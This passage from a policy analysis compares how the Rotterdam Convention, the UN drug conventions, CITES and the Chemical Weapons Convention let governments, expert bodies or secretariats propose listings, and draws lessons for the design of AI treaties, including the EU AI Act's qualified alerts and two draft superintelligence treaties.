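The convention has a separate route for countries in this position. Under Article 6, a developing country, or one with an economy in transition, can propose a severely hazardous pesticide formulation that is causing problems under the conditions of use in its territory. A formulation is the product as sold, at a particular strength and form, such as a powder or a liquid concentrate. One country is enough, and it doesn't need to have banned the product. The country describes the incidents, and the secretariat collects further information for the committee.

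Senegal made the first proposal in 2001, about a powder that farmers used to treat peanut seeds. It reported ten cases of men who had handled the powder without protective equipment, three of whom died. Chad's proposal was based on one death. In June 2011 a 60-year-old technician fell ill an hour after spraying fenthion on a nesting site of grain-eating birds, although he had worn a mask, gloves and overalls. He died after a relapse four days later. Chad told the secretariat that it would keep using fenthion until it had an alternative, so it would have had no ban or severe restriction to notify under Article 5.

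The Rotterdam Convention's *Database of Severely Hazardous Pesticide Formulations* has 12 entries for proposals that seven countries made under this route. The results below also draw on later meeting records.

| Country | Year published or submitted | Active ingredients | Entries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senegal | 2001 | Benomyl, carbofuran and thiram | 1 | Listed in 2004 |
| Burkina Faso | 2010 | Paraquat | 1 | Recommended, but still without consensus in 2025 |
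| Chad | 2012 | Fenthion | 1 | Listed in 2025 |
| Georgia | 2015 | Dimethoate | 1 | Committee did not recommend it |
| Colombia | 2015 | Carbofuran | 1 | Met the criteria, but dropped when the Conference listed carbofuran itself |
| Uruguay | 2017 | Paraquat; methyl-parathion | 2 | Incomplete, so never published |
| Georgia | 2017 | Lambda-cyhalothrin | 1 | Sent to the committee; not listed |
| Laos | 2022 | Cypermethrin (two strengths); emamectin benzoate; methomyl | 4 | Sent to the committee; not listed |

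Two of the 12 entries led to a listing of the formulation, and in Colombia's case the parties listed the active ingredient through a different procedure. That is a poor result for more than two decades, but the committee is not solely to blame. It judged that the Burkinabe and Chadian proposals deserved a listing, and the long delays came afterwards at the Conference.

The committee has also been unsure what should count as evidence. It reviewed four of these proposals in September 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). A year later, it found that none of the three proposals then before it met the criteria. The criteria are more flexible than those for a ban so that any country can raise an alarm based on incidents in the field. Members have disagreed about whether effects such as headaches are serious enough to justify a worldwide exchange of information. A task group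 has been rewriting the incident report forms, and the group's work was on the committee's agenda for September 2026.

### Chrysotile asbestos and the consensus rule

A chemical that clears either route can still go unlisted, because one party can block a consensus. The best-known example is chrysotile, or white asbestos. The committee recommended it, and in 2006 the Conference agreed that it met the criteria for listing. At the 2011 Conference, Australia, Chile and the EU were among those that supported listing it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, which blocked the listing.

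The parties tried again to list chrysotile at later meetings. In May 2025 six of them opposed the listing, and the Conference deferred the decision to its next session. More evidence, or a ban from a third region, would hardly have helped, because the parties had already agreed in 2006 that chrysotile qualified.

Chrysotile was one of ten candidates in 2025. The table gives the results from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

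| Candidate | Result | Reported opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbosulfan | Listed | None |
| Fenthion, ultra-low-volume formulations | Listed | None |
| Acetochlor | Deferred | Several parties |
| Chlorpyrifos | Deferred | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Deferred | Six parties |
| Iprodione | Deferred | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Deferred | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
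| Methyl bromide | Deferred | Iran, Russia; India had reservations |
| Paraquat | Deferred | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Deferred | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela |

Chlorpyrifos is the strangest of these cases, because the Stockholm Conference, meeting in the same building, listed it for elimination on 4 May, four days before the Rotterdam Conference gave up on the much milder step of telling importers about it. The Stockholm parties had agreed to a long list of exemptions, and they could have voted if talks had failed. In the Rotterdam meeting, Russia argued that the chemical did not meet the criteria, and the convention does not allow a vote on adding chemicals to Annex III.

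An Annex III listing bans nothing, but some governments still oppose listings. Several developing countries said in 2025 that they were worried about trade. Private certification bodies, which set standards for crops such as coffee and cotton, may treat a listing as a reason to prohibit a pesticide on certified farms. *Unblocking the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), published by PAN UK, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, argues that failing to list a chemical won't stop these schemes from restricting it. Observers at the 2025 meeting similarly reported that the major certifiers already classed the blocked chemicals as hazardous. If they are right, blocking a listing gains exporters little, but the governments that do so evidently believe that a listing has commercial effects well beyond its legal ones.

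In 2023, supporters of listing the blocked chemicals proposed a new annex for them, which would apply only to countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority needed to amend the convention. In 2025 Kazakhstan, which had been among the countries objecting to chrysotile in 2011, proposed that any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings could be taken off the agenda, but it withdrew the idea after discussion. The Conference settled on measures such as more training for committee members, although some parties had pointed out that the committee was doing its job and that the blocking happened at the Conference.

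### What a two-region rule would mean for AI

If an AI treaty copied Article 5, the process of listing a capability could start only after governments in two regions had each restricted it by law, based on their own risk assessments. Few states have a regulator that could do this. The regulator would need legal power over the systems, staff able to test them, and access to models that a foreign company may hold. Most other countries would have to wait for those few to act, even if the capability was badly hurting them.

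Some of that difficulty comes from a requirement that makes more sense for pesticides, whose danger depends on local conditions such as whether farmers can afford gloves. An AI system that can break into defended networks can attack from anywhere. Defences vary between countries, but a competent test in one would give the others most of the information they needed. A treaty could therefore let a second government rely on the first one's tests. Countries without laboratories could then submit notifications, but the second notification would add political support and very little new evidence.

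Matching the notifications would also be harder for AI capabilities. The United Nations (2025) notice of the carbosulfan listing identifies the pesticide by a registry number, so two governments can easily tell that they have banned the same chemical. Capabilities have no such numbers. One government might prohibit models that can find and exploit software flaws unaided, while another might require a licence for any model above a certain score on a hacking test. Whoever decided whether these were the same restriction would have much of the power that the two-region rule is supposed to give to governments. The drafters would also have to leave out the clause on deliberate misuse, since misuse is a large part of the worry about AI.

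Delay is another problem. The convention's definition of a ban would help, because it includes refusals of first-time approval, so a regulator could notify a restriction imposed before a system's release. But terbufos was not listed until about two years after the committee accepted its notifications, and an AI developer might release several new models in that time.

An AI version of Article 6 would let a country that had suffered an attack or accident file a report even if it had no regulator. This seems worth copying if the treaty specifies in advance what an incident report must show. But a country could use the provision only after harm had occurred, and investigators would have to establish that an AI system had caused it.

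A lighter threshold would require several governments to sponsor a proposal, without requiring any of them to pass a ban first. It would keep some protection against a single state acting out of rivalry, and small states could join others that had better evidence. But allies can easily meet such a threshold. The joint Novichok proposal had sponsors on two continents, and Russia still called it politically motivated.

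## The case for letting an independent expert body propose: the UN drug conventions and the EU AI Act

Russia's complaint about the joint Novichok proposal would have been harder to make if the proposal had come from a board of scientists with no military interests and no vote on the Executive Council. A government that dislikes an independent expert body's proposal has to argue about the evidence, or at least has one less excuse for avoiding it.

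An expert body can also monitor a field continuously. A foreign ministry usually takes an interest in a chemical or a drug only after something has gone wrong, and then has to find people who understand it. A standing committee collects reports from many countries and can connect a death in one with a drug seizure in another. It can also file a proposal that many governments would support but none wants to sign, perhaps because the manufacturer belongs to an ally or because the evidence came from spies. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board could not file such a proposal on Novichoks in 2018 because its role was only to advise.

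The UN drug conventions go further and let expert bodies, as well as governments, propose additions to their control lists. They are the best available test of whether this works as well as its supporters hope.

### The two bodies that can file

The control lists are called schedules in the 1961 and 1971 conventions and tables in the 1988 convention. Under the 1961 convention, a party or WHO that has information which "in its opinion" may require a change to the schedules "shall notify" the UN Secretary-General and supply that information. Because this requirement depends on the notifier's own opinion, nobody can force a reluctant party or WHO to notify. The 1988 convention has almost the same wording for a party or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB).

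The UN's Economic and Social Council elects INCB's 13 members to serve in a personal capacity for five years, according to the UN Information Service (2023). The members decide together whether to file a notification, which INCB sends in its own name.

WHO's experts have no legal right to propose substances for control. The organisation's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses substances and advises the Director-General, who makes recommendations to the UN on WHO's behalf. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members and decides how many to invite to each meeting. Under the review guidelines that WHO (2009) drafted for its Executive Board, the Director-General passes on the committee's advice "as appropriate", which seems to leave some room to hold it back. The Director-General, in turn, heads an organisation that governments run and fund.

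### How WHO decides what to review

WHO's Executive Board adopted the guidelines in January 2010, and officials call them the "blue book". Any one of four events starts a critical review, which is WHO's full assessment of a substance:

- A party notifies the Secretary-General about the scheduling of the substance.
- The Commission on Narcotic Drugs explicitly asks for a review.
- The Expert Committee carries out a shorter pre-review and recommends a full one.
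- WHO receives information that someone is making the substance secretly, that it poses an especially serious risk, and that no party recognises a medical use for it.

Governments control the first two, but the others can begin without them. A pre-review is particularly easy to start. WHO's staff, any single member of the committee, or a representative of an outside organisation invited to the meeting, such as INCB or certain NGOs, can propose one. One pharmacologist can therefore get a drug onto the agenda, but the committee decides whether the evidence justifies going further.

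WHO often learns of new synthetic drugs through reports of secret manufacture. It said such reports led it to review the substances it recommended for control in March 2025, when the Commission accepted all its recommendations. A year later, on WHO's advice, the Commission added two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid to the control lists (WHO, 2026). WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* lists more recent drugs, including cychlorphine, for review in October 2026.

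For each critical review, WHO's staff send a questionnaire to health ministries and compile the evidence under 18 headings, from chemistry and addiction to the effects of existing controls. Two experts from WHO's advisory panels check the draft, and the committee receives the final document at least 30 days before it meets. Members must sign a statement about conflicts of interest. Industry scientists may advise working groups but may not attend the committee's meeting.

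The committee starts with the 1961 convention. It asks whether the substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to a drug already on the schedules, or whether it is "convertible" into one, meaning that a clandestine manufacturer could easily and profitably make the drug from it. If neither is true, the committee turns to the 1971 convention, where the main criteria are dependence, effects on the mind and the scale of the social problem.

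Under the 1961 convention, the Commission may only accept or reject what WHO recommends, with one exception. When WHO recommends a drug for both Schedule I and the stricter Schedule IV, the Commission may choose Schedule I alone. Under the guidelines, the Commission is expected to base any refusal on administrative or social reasons and not to dispute the medical findings.

The same rule applies to transfers between schedules and to removals. When a government files a proposal and WHO recommends no change, the Commission has nothing to vote on. WHO can therefore block governments' proposals as well as make its own.

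### Sixteen chemicals from INCB and two from the United States

In March 2024 the Commission added 18 precursors to Table I of the 1988 convention. INCB had proposed 16 of them and the United States had proposed the other two. INCB had recommended adding all 18.

INCB made its proposals because traffickers were replacing listed chemicals with substitutes, a problem that any control list may face. After governments listed three precursors of amphetamine and methamphetamine in 2014, 2019 and 2020, seizures of those chemicals fell, but traffickers switched to substitutes. Much the same happened with MDMA (ecstasy) after a listing in 2019. By May 2023 INCB was concerned about a growing number of incidents involving three of the substitutes.

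INCB decided to propose the three chemicals together with 13 close chemical relatives, so that traffickers could not just switch again. INCB's *Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board* (2023) covers nine of the 16 chemicals, and a companion notification covers the other seven. In August, two months after the filing, a seizure of one of the 13 relatives was reported. When INCB finished its assessment in November, it still knew of no seizure of the other 12.

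The convention's test is whether a substance "is frequently used" to make illicit drugs. Nobody had caught traffickers using the twelve chemicals, so they can hardly meet that test in the ordinary sense. INCB instead found that they were highly suitable for making such drugs and were direct substitutes for the chemicals already in use. It also relied on a 2022 resolution of the Commission. According to the UN Information Service, the decision put that resolution into practice.

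So governments had endorsed the boldest part of the proposal before INCB filed it. The case shows that an expert body can act before harm occurs, which many people would want for AI. It is weaker evidence that experts would do so against governments' wishes. Fifty-five governments commented on the first group of chemicals and 58 on the second, and none objected. The chemicals had no known legitimate use except in small amounts for research, so listing them burdened almost nobody. Listing an AI capability would rarely be so simple, because a system that can find flaws in software is also useful to the people who repair them.

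The United States had a more direct motive for proposing its two chemicals, which traffickers use to make fentanyl. In its letter, reproduced in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2024), it reported 69,943 US overdose deaths involving fentanyl in 2021. It asked INCB to finish its assessment before the Commission's March 2024 session, and INCB did.

| Step | INCB's 16 chemicals | The two US chemicals |
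| --- | --- | --- |
| INCB's public reports first cover them | 2013 for one group, 2022 for the other | 2020 and 2021 |
| Filing | 16 June 2023 | 5 July 2023 |
| Questionnaire to governments | 17 July 2023 | 3 August 2023 |
| INCB's recommendation | 23 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 |
| Commission's decision | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Entry into force | 3 December 2024 | 3 December 2024 |

Both sets of proposals took about 17 months from filing to entry into force. But INCB's continuous monitoring did not lead it to propose two of the chemicals early. It had known of incidents involving one of its 16 chemicals since 2012, and had been publishing information about one of the fentanyl precursors for about three years when the United States filed. INCB could have proposed either of them sooner, though it may have had good reason to wait, since frequent use is one of the treaty's criteria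 and incidents with the amphetamine and ecstasy precursors rose sharply only from late 2022.

INCB also assessed its own 16 proposals, and under the convention its assessment is decisive on scientific matters. It can also help gather the evidence. INCB reports that its Operation Backup supported an assessment of amphetamine-type precursors for possible listing. Nobody objected in 2023, because nobody disagreed with the result. In a disputed case, a government could fairly complain that INCB's 13 members had both made the argument for listing a substance and judged it.

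### Bolivia's request to review the coca leaf

The other recent test was far more contentious. Coca leaf has been in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, alongside cocaine, since the treaty began. People in the Andes have chewed it for thousands of years. Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, puts the leaf's cocaine content at between 0.2% and 0.8% and compares its effect to that of coffee. Bolivia requested a review of the leaf in June 2023, and Colombia endorsed the request a year later. They wanted to loosen controls rather than add a substance, but the request had to go through the same procedure.

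WHO's review of coca leaf was long and fairly open. Deus Mubangizi, the WHO director responsible, told critics at a meeting in Vienna that WHO had issued an open call for experts to prepare the review, sent a questionnaire to every member state and heard from the public twice. CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025) unofficially records the exchange. The outside academics who prepared the review spent a year on the literature and found no evidence that using coca leaf causes clinically meaningful harm to public health.

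The Expert Committee met in October 2025, and in December WHO announced that it would recommend no change. The committee accepted that traditional chewing and coca tea did not appear to pose significant public health risks. It relied instead on the expanding cocaine market and on how easily and profitably people can turn the leaf into cocaine.

The Commission held no vote when it met in March 2026 because WHO had not proposed a change. Bolivia could not ask the Economic and Social Council to review the result either, because under the 1961 convention the Council reviews Commission decisions that amend the schedules, and the Commission had made none. The request, made by one government and backed by another, ended when WHO adopted the advice of 14 experts.

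### A legal question in front of a scientific committee

Much of the argument since then has been about the word "convertible". *Coca review denouement*, from TNI, the research and advocacy group Jelsma belongs to, argues that conversion means changing one molecule into another, whereas a solvent only extracts cocaine that is already in the leaf. The academics' own report described the process as physical separation. According to TNI, the committee had never relied on convertibility or ease of extraction to recommend listing a plant, even when it reviewed cannabis, khat and poppy straw.

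Mubangizi answered that the convention does not use a chemical definition, and that any process that turns a substance into a controlled one can count as conversion. WHO's own background paper traces the idea to a 1931 treaty that defined conversion as transformation "by a chemical process", which supports the critics. But it also quotes a 1954 resolution directing WHO to treat doubtful cases as convertible. WHO's reading is therefore defensible, though TNI seems right that applying it to a plant was new.

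The critics also doubt that removing the leaf from the schedule would do any harm. TNI estimates that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to extract a kilogram of cocaine. This is a good answer to fears about tea in supermarkets, but it is less convincing for fresh leaf near the fields, where TNI accepts that extraction may be simple. TNI's better argument is that other articles of the drug treaties would still control coca growing and cocaine production. When someone asked Mubangizi what evidence showed that the leaf's listing prevented cocaine production, he did not answer the question but replied that production was rising and that controls should if anything be stronger.

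A US delegate made perhaps the most useful comment at the meeting, saying that the committee's job is to make scientific findings but that many of the issues came down to linguistic or legal interpretation. WHO's officials replied that the committee had legal advice from WHO, UNODC and INCB. The experts therefore did not have to guess at the law, but two of their three sources of advice help run the system Bolivia was challenging.

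It is unclear whether the experts were independent. TNI says their reasoning appears influenced by warnings from France, Peru and the United States, but its evidence is mainly that the arguments were similar, and the experts could have reached similar conclusions on their own. Mubangizi said the members had reached full consensus. Jelsma points out that none of the 14 came from the Andean region or had special expertise in coca, so their agreement may partly reflect how the group was composed.

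Jelsma describes an earlier and more troubling episode, in which a 1995 WHO research project found that traditional coca use appeared to have no negative health effects, and US threats to cut WHO's funding prevented its publication. This is a campaigner's account of events three decades ago. If this account is correct, WHO's experts were free to do the research, but a government that disliked the findings could block their publication because it helped fund WHO.

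Bolivia's case is a poor argument against letting experts propose, because a government made the request and the problem was WHO's power to block it. If the Commission had been free to vote after hearing WHO's advice, Bolivia might well have lost, but governments would have had to take responsibility for the result.

### Asking Switzerland to file

Under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, scientists can start a proposal without having the right to file one. The treaty's Animals Committee and Plants Committee periodically review the species on Appendices I and II to see whether they still belong there. Only a party may propose a change, but Resolution Conf. 14.8, as revised at the 2013 CITES conference, gives the committees a way to start the process.

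When a committee concludes that a species should move to another appendix or come off the list, the countries where it lives get the first chance to file the proposal. If none of them is willing, the secretariat must ask Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official documents as its depositary, to file it. The proposal must include comments from the countries where the species lives, and the Conference of the Parties then decides on it. A later CITES paper proposed letting the committees choose whether to use this route.

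The resolution covers only species that CITES already lists, so it does not let the committees add new ones. Committees that can prepare proposals may also find none to make. Another CITES decision asked the two committees to prepare proposals, where appropriate, after a review of how the appendices name certain animals and plants, and the depositary would then submit them. A CITES paper for the 2013 conference reports that the Plants Committee found no cases that needed a proposal. The Animals Committee could not be certain that any change would leave the scope of the original listings unaltered.

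An AI treaty could borrow this arrangement and extend it to new listings. Only governments could formally make proposals, but the depositary government would file them on the experts' behalf. This would work only if the depositary were willing to file. Switzerland risks little when it passes on a committee's view that a plant no longer needs strict protection. A small state asked to file a proposal restricting the leading American or Chinese AI models would face much more pressure, and might refuse. The treaty would need to make filing an administrative duty, so that the depositary could truthfully say it had no choice.

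### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

The closest existing power over AI belongs to the EU AI Act's scientific panel. The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and places extra duties on the developers of those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 90 lets the panel issue a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

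The panel may, by simple majority, send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. It must set out the facts and its reasons, and may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. The panel's 60 members took up their appointments on 1 June 2026, so by December they had had only six months to use this power.

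After an alert, the European Commission may demand documents from the developer or test the model itself. It may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its test results and its number of users. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission adds the model to a published list.

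The EU panel's power to send alerts is weaker than INCB's right to propose. The Secretary-General must circulate an INCB proposal to every party, but the European Commission can choose whether to examine a model after an alert. In treaty terms, an alert is closer to a petition than to a proposal, although the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a formal warning from its own scientists.

An alert also concerns only one model and does not add a capability to a list. If the panel found that a model could break into defended networks unaided, its alert could bring that model under the stricter duties, but it would not create a rule requiring control of every model with the same ability. The criteria in the annex are the Act's closest equivalent to a list of capabilities, and the European Commission amends them itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

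However, the panel has no blocking power like WHO's over coca, because the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, whatever the panel thinks. But if the panel gives good reasons, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over information the panel needs for its work. WHO's committee depends largely on published research and on what governments and others choose to send. Developers hold much of the evidence about AI, so this access to their information may matter more than the panel's power to send alerts.

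The mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not allow it to issue a formal alert about a model or propose that governments control anything. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and produce an annual summary report, which the resolution says should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

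Governments could widen that mandate, which would be quicker than setting up a new body. But they might then choose the members differently, because a government may care much more about who can start a case against its largest companies than about who summarises the literature.

### Do experts have the authority to propose?

One objection is that a few unelected scientists can start a process that can restrict a country's trade, cost its companies money and, under the drug conventions, lead to prison sentences. The usual reply is that the experts only propose listings, which governments then accept or reject.

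That reply is sound for INCB's precursors, because only the Commission's member governments voted on the listings. It also works for WHO under the 1971 convention, because the Commission can go against WHO's recommendation. But it is only half true of the 1961 convention, under which governments cannot adopt what WHO opposes. For the reply to work for an AI treaty, governments' own proposals would have to reach a vote even when the experts advised against them, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention when the Director-General's evaluation is unfavourable.

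It would also help if the people who propose a listing were not the people who assess it. The drafters should define the treaty's terms themselves or give that job to lawyers who answer to the parties. An entry for systems that can break into "defended" networks "unaided" would raise the same kind of problem as "convertible", because it would leave unclear how good the defences must be and whether a system acts unaided if a person chose the target. Scientists can report what a system did in a test, but they have no special authority to say what governments meant by those words.

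The treaty would also have to specify how much agreement the panel needs to make a proposal. Mubangizi told the Vienna meeting that WHO's committee works by consensus and normally postpones a decision when it cannot reach consensus. AI experts disagree widely about what model tests prove, so a consensus rule could stop a panel from proposing anything. A simple-majority rule would avoid that, but a proposal that nearly half the panel opposed would give reluctant governments an easy reason to vote no.

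Finally, experts with other jobs do not watch a field continuously. The committee that considered coca met for three days in October 2025 and next met a year later, for four days. AI developers can release several generations of models in a year. Between meetings, WHO's permanent staff collect the data, prepare the reviews and draw up the questionnaires.

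## The case for letting the secretariat propose

A treaty could also let permanent staff, like those who continue WHO's work between committee meetings, file proposals themselves. The argument is strongest for a treaty's own secretariat, which receives reports from every party, works all year and can act within days.

The case is stronger still when the reports are confidential. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments would have to report medium-sized training runs to a new agency before the runs began, and hand over the training code. They would also update a register of their larger chip clusters at least every 90 days. The agency could test the resulting models. It would keep the reports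 confidential unless it found a violation, and governments could not access models trained elsewhere unless the owners agreed.

Suppose reports from five countries together showed that a new training method was producing dangerous systems with little computing power. The agency's staff might be the only people who could see this. If only governments could propose changes, the staff would have to persuade a government to act on evidence they could not share with it.

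But a secretariat has this overview only if governments report to it, and they often don't, as the Rotterdam Convention's missing import decisions show. An AI secretariat would probably need its own inspectors to know more than the best-informed governments.

UNODC, which provides the secretariat for the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, monitors substances across much of the world but cannot propose listing any of them. CND Blog's *Legal, Scientific, and Regulatory Challenges in Scheduling Substances* (2024), an unofficial record of a meeting, reports that UNODC's early warning system was monitoring 1,259 substances from 147 countries and territories.

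### From checking forms to changing the rules

The table arranges the roles a secretariat can have in a listing, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Role | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Check that a proposal is complete | Stockholm and Rotterdam secretariats |
| Circulate it and collect comments | UN Secretary-General and the Commission's secretariat, under the drug conventions |
| Help a party prepare it | Stockholm secretariat; UNODC, for the United Kingdom in 2014 |
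| Evaluate it or make a recommendation | OPCW Director-General; CITES secretariat |
| Propose a change | No secretariat under the treaties compared here; the Director-General in two draft treaties on superintelligence |
| Put a change into effect before governments decide | As above |

Even the clerical roles allow some influence. UNODC explains that under the 1961 and 1971 drug conventions, the Secretary-General sends parties the original notification and any other information he considers relevant. The Commission's secretariat then prepares the note that governments have in front of them when they vote.

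A secretariat that helps a party prepare a proposal can come close to proposing. In January 2014 the United Kingdom asked for international control of mephedrone, a stimulant sold as a "legal high". CND Blog's *Change in the scope of control of substances* (2015) records the British delegate saying that UNODC had helped the UK "navigate the notification process". A smaller government might need a secretariat to do most of the drafting.

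A secretariat that may draft proposals needs only one willing government to file them. The right to file proposals itself would matter mainly when every government refused, when the evidence was too confidential to share, or when there was no time to find a sponsor. These situations may be rare for pesticides but seem more likely for AI, where a few governments host the leading developers and the evidence may come from inside those companies.

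No international secretariat can propose AI capabilities for a treaty control list today, although the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

### An emergency power that lasts 30 days

Under the draft published with the book, a Director-General would head the agency's secretariat and answer to an Executive Council of 15 governments. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to governments elected by region.

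The Director-General would propose changes to the treaty's technical definitions and safeguards. Any party could propose amending the treaty itself, but the draft gives parties no express right to propose technical changes. Parties, researchers and companies could petition the agency's research division to reconsider what research the treaty restricts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the parties propose technical changes, not the Director-General.

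If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could put three kinds of change into effect at once:

- changes to the limits on how much computing a training run may use
- changes to the size at which a cluster of chips comes under monitoring
- changes to the boundaries of restricted research

An urgent change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would first seek consensus. If it had reached none after 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of the members present and voting.

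A quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten of its 15 member governments. If exactly ten attended and all voted, six could keep the change in force and so extend a worldwide limit. Abstentions could lower that number, because "present and voting" normally excludes them, as it does at the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. If four of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough.

With full attendance and no abstentions, a change would need eight votes. If the five permanent members all voted against it, the other ten could still pass it. The five couldn't prevent a vote by walking out, because the remaining ten would be a quorum. But if a sixth member joined them, the council would have no quorum, and the change would lapse on the 30th day. Staying away would therefore be the easier way to block a change, since it would take six governments, and defeating the change in a full vote would take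 eight. The drafters could remove the incentive to stay away by requiring eight votes whatever the attendance, much as the 1971 and 1988 drug conventions require 36.

### What a great-power veto changes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) revises this design. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The draft keeps the 30-day rule but replaces the large council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body, again under a Director-General, takes over the secretariat's work.

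| | Draft published with the book | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council | 15 governments | United States and China at first |
| Ordinary technical changes | Need a majority of the council | Stand unless a council member vetoes them |
| Urgent changes after 30 days | Lapse without majority approval | Lapse unless every council member agrees |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
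| Regular budget | Paid by all parties | Paid by council members only |
| Reports on training runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |

Under the first draft, a Director-General could keep an urgent change in force over American and Chinese objections by persuading enough other governments, but under the MIRI draft either country could end the change alone. The Director-General could still propose changes, but would probably check with Washington and Beijing first, so some proposals would never be made. The veto would be most damaging when the danger comes from a company in one of those two countries, because that is when an independent proposer is most useful.

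It isn't clear whether a veto could take effect during the first 30 days of an emergency change. The MIRI draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no express exception for emergencies. MIRI's *Summary* describes the emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which is compatible with their ending sooner.

The argument from confidential information is also weaker under the MIRI draft, which requires the technical body to give the two council members, the United States and China, everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The body's staff might still know more than other governments, but they would know little that those two did not.

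For routine changes, however, the Director-General might have more freedom than under the first draft. A change would need no vote and would stand unless the United States or China objected. Oddly, if the council did nothing, an urgent change would lapse, while the same change made through the ordinary procedure would stand.

Scher and colleagues defend the veto as realistic. They argue that no agreement would be viable without the United States and China, and that major powers will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They also say that their structure lets the technical body decide quickly. A limit would be hard to enforce in either country if that country had voted against it, so the first draft may give the Director-General more formal power than anyone could use.

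### Why both drafts limit computing and research

Both drafts ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require governments to report smaller runs above 10²². They also restrict research that could make powerful systems easier to build, but neither draft lists capabilities. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use computing power as a proxy.

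The same paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to keep restricting the same capability. The research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but a single invention can reduce the computing needed faster than the trend does. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress.

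Somebody must be able to change numerical limits quickly, and a secretariat is well suited to doing so because everyone can tell what the new limit is. But a Director-General who wrote the definition and test for a capability listing in an emergency would be making much larger choices about what to control.

Both drafts do let the agency respond to capabilities in another way. It may test models trained within the limits and use the results to help decide whether the limits should change. If monitoring of a training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can also order a pause, which may cover a whole class of training runs and last until the agency considers them safe.

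This power to order a pause is the closest either draft comes to a provisional capability listing, and it has weaker safeguards than a change to the computing limits. The pause has no 30-day limit. The order needs no council vote under the first draft, though it could presumably be vetoed under the MIRI draft. A treaty that gave a secretariat this power would need to define "worrisome" and set an end date.

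### Provisional control under the drug conventions

The drug conventions also allow temporary controls before a final decision, but they leave the choice to governments. Under the 1961 convention, parties must consider applying Schedule I controls to a newly notified substance that is not already in Schedule I or II. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, but not WHO or the UN Secretary-General, may order all parties to apply these controls until it makes its final decision.

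The 1971 convention is weaker on provisional controls. If the notification suggests that a substance belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, each party must consider adopting them, but nobody can order it to do so. UNODC describes no such step for precursors under the 1988 convention.

Governments have rarely used these powers. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) reports that the British request on mephedrone was the first time anyone had invoked provisional control. Because the UK acted under the 1971 convention, other governments could ignore the request. The Commission adopted binding controls on 13 March 2015 (UK government, *UK secures UN ban on ‘legal high’ mephedrone*, 2015), about 14 months after the UK first asked. A binding provisional order could have protected other countries for much of that time.

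At the 2024 meeting that CND Blog recorded, one speaker said the standard process takes at best several months to a year from identifying a substance to voting on it. The speaker suggested exploring provisional control for new synthetic drugs but noted that the treaties give few details on how to apply it.

Hallam and colleagues object that provisional control comes before WHO's scientific review. This did little harm with mephedrone, since the Commission listed the drug after WHO reviewed it. Provisional control could do more harm with a drug like ketamine, which some people take for recreation but which is also an anaesthetic, and often the only one available in poorer countries. Of 74 countries that answered a WHO questionnaire, 70 used ketamine medically. In 2006, WHO's Expert Committee found that there was not enough evidence to list it. The committee again advised against listing in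 2012, when it heard warnings that listing could cause a public health crisis in countries with no affordable alternative.

If a secretariat had imposed emergency controls on ketamine, patients might have lost access to surgery before experts had assessed the evidence. An emergency limit on AI training would usually be easier to reverse. A developer would lose time and money, but people could keep using existing systems. Emergency controls on a system that hospitals or security teams already relied on would be much more like controls on ketamine, so a treaty could reasonably require a vote before they took effect.

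### Dependence on governments for money and jobs

Secretariats depend on governments for their budgets, and governments usually choose their leaders. The cases that Hallam and colleagues describe suggest that this can limit an organisation's influence. They are weak evidence, because they come from a paper by two groups that advocate drug policy reform and mostly concern WHO and INCB, which are not treaty secretariats.

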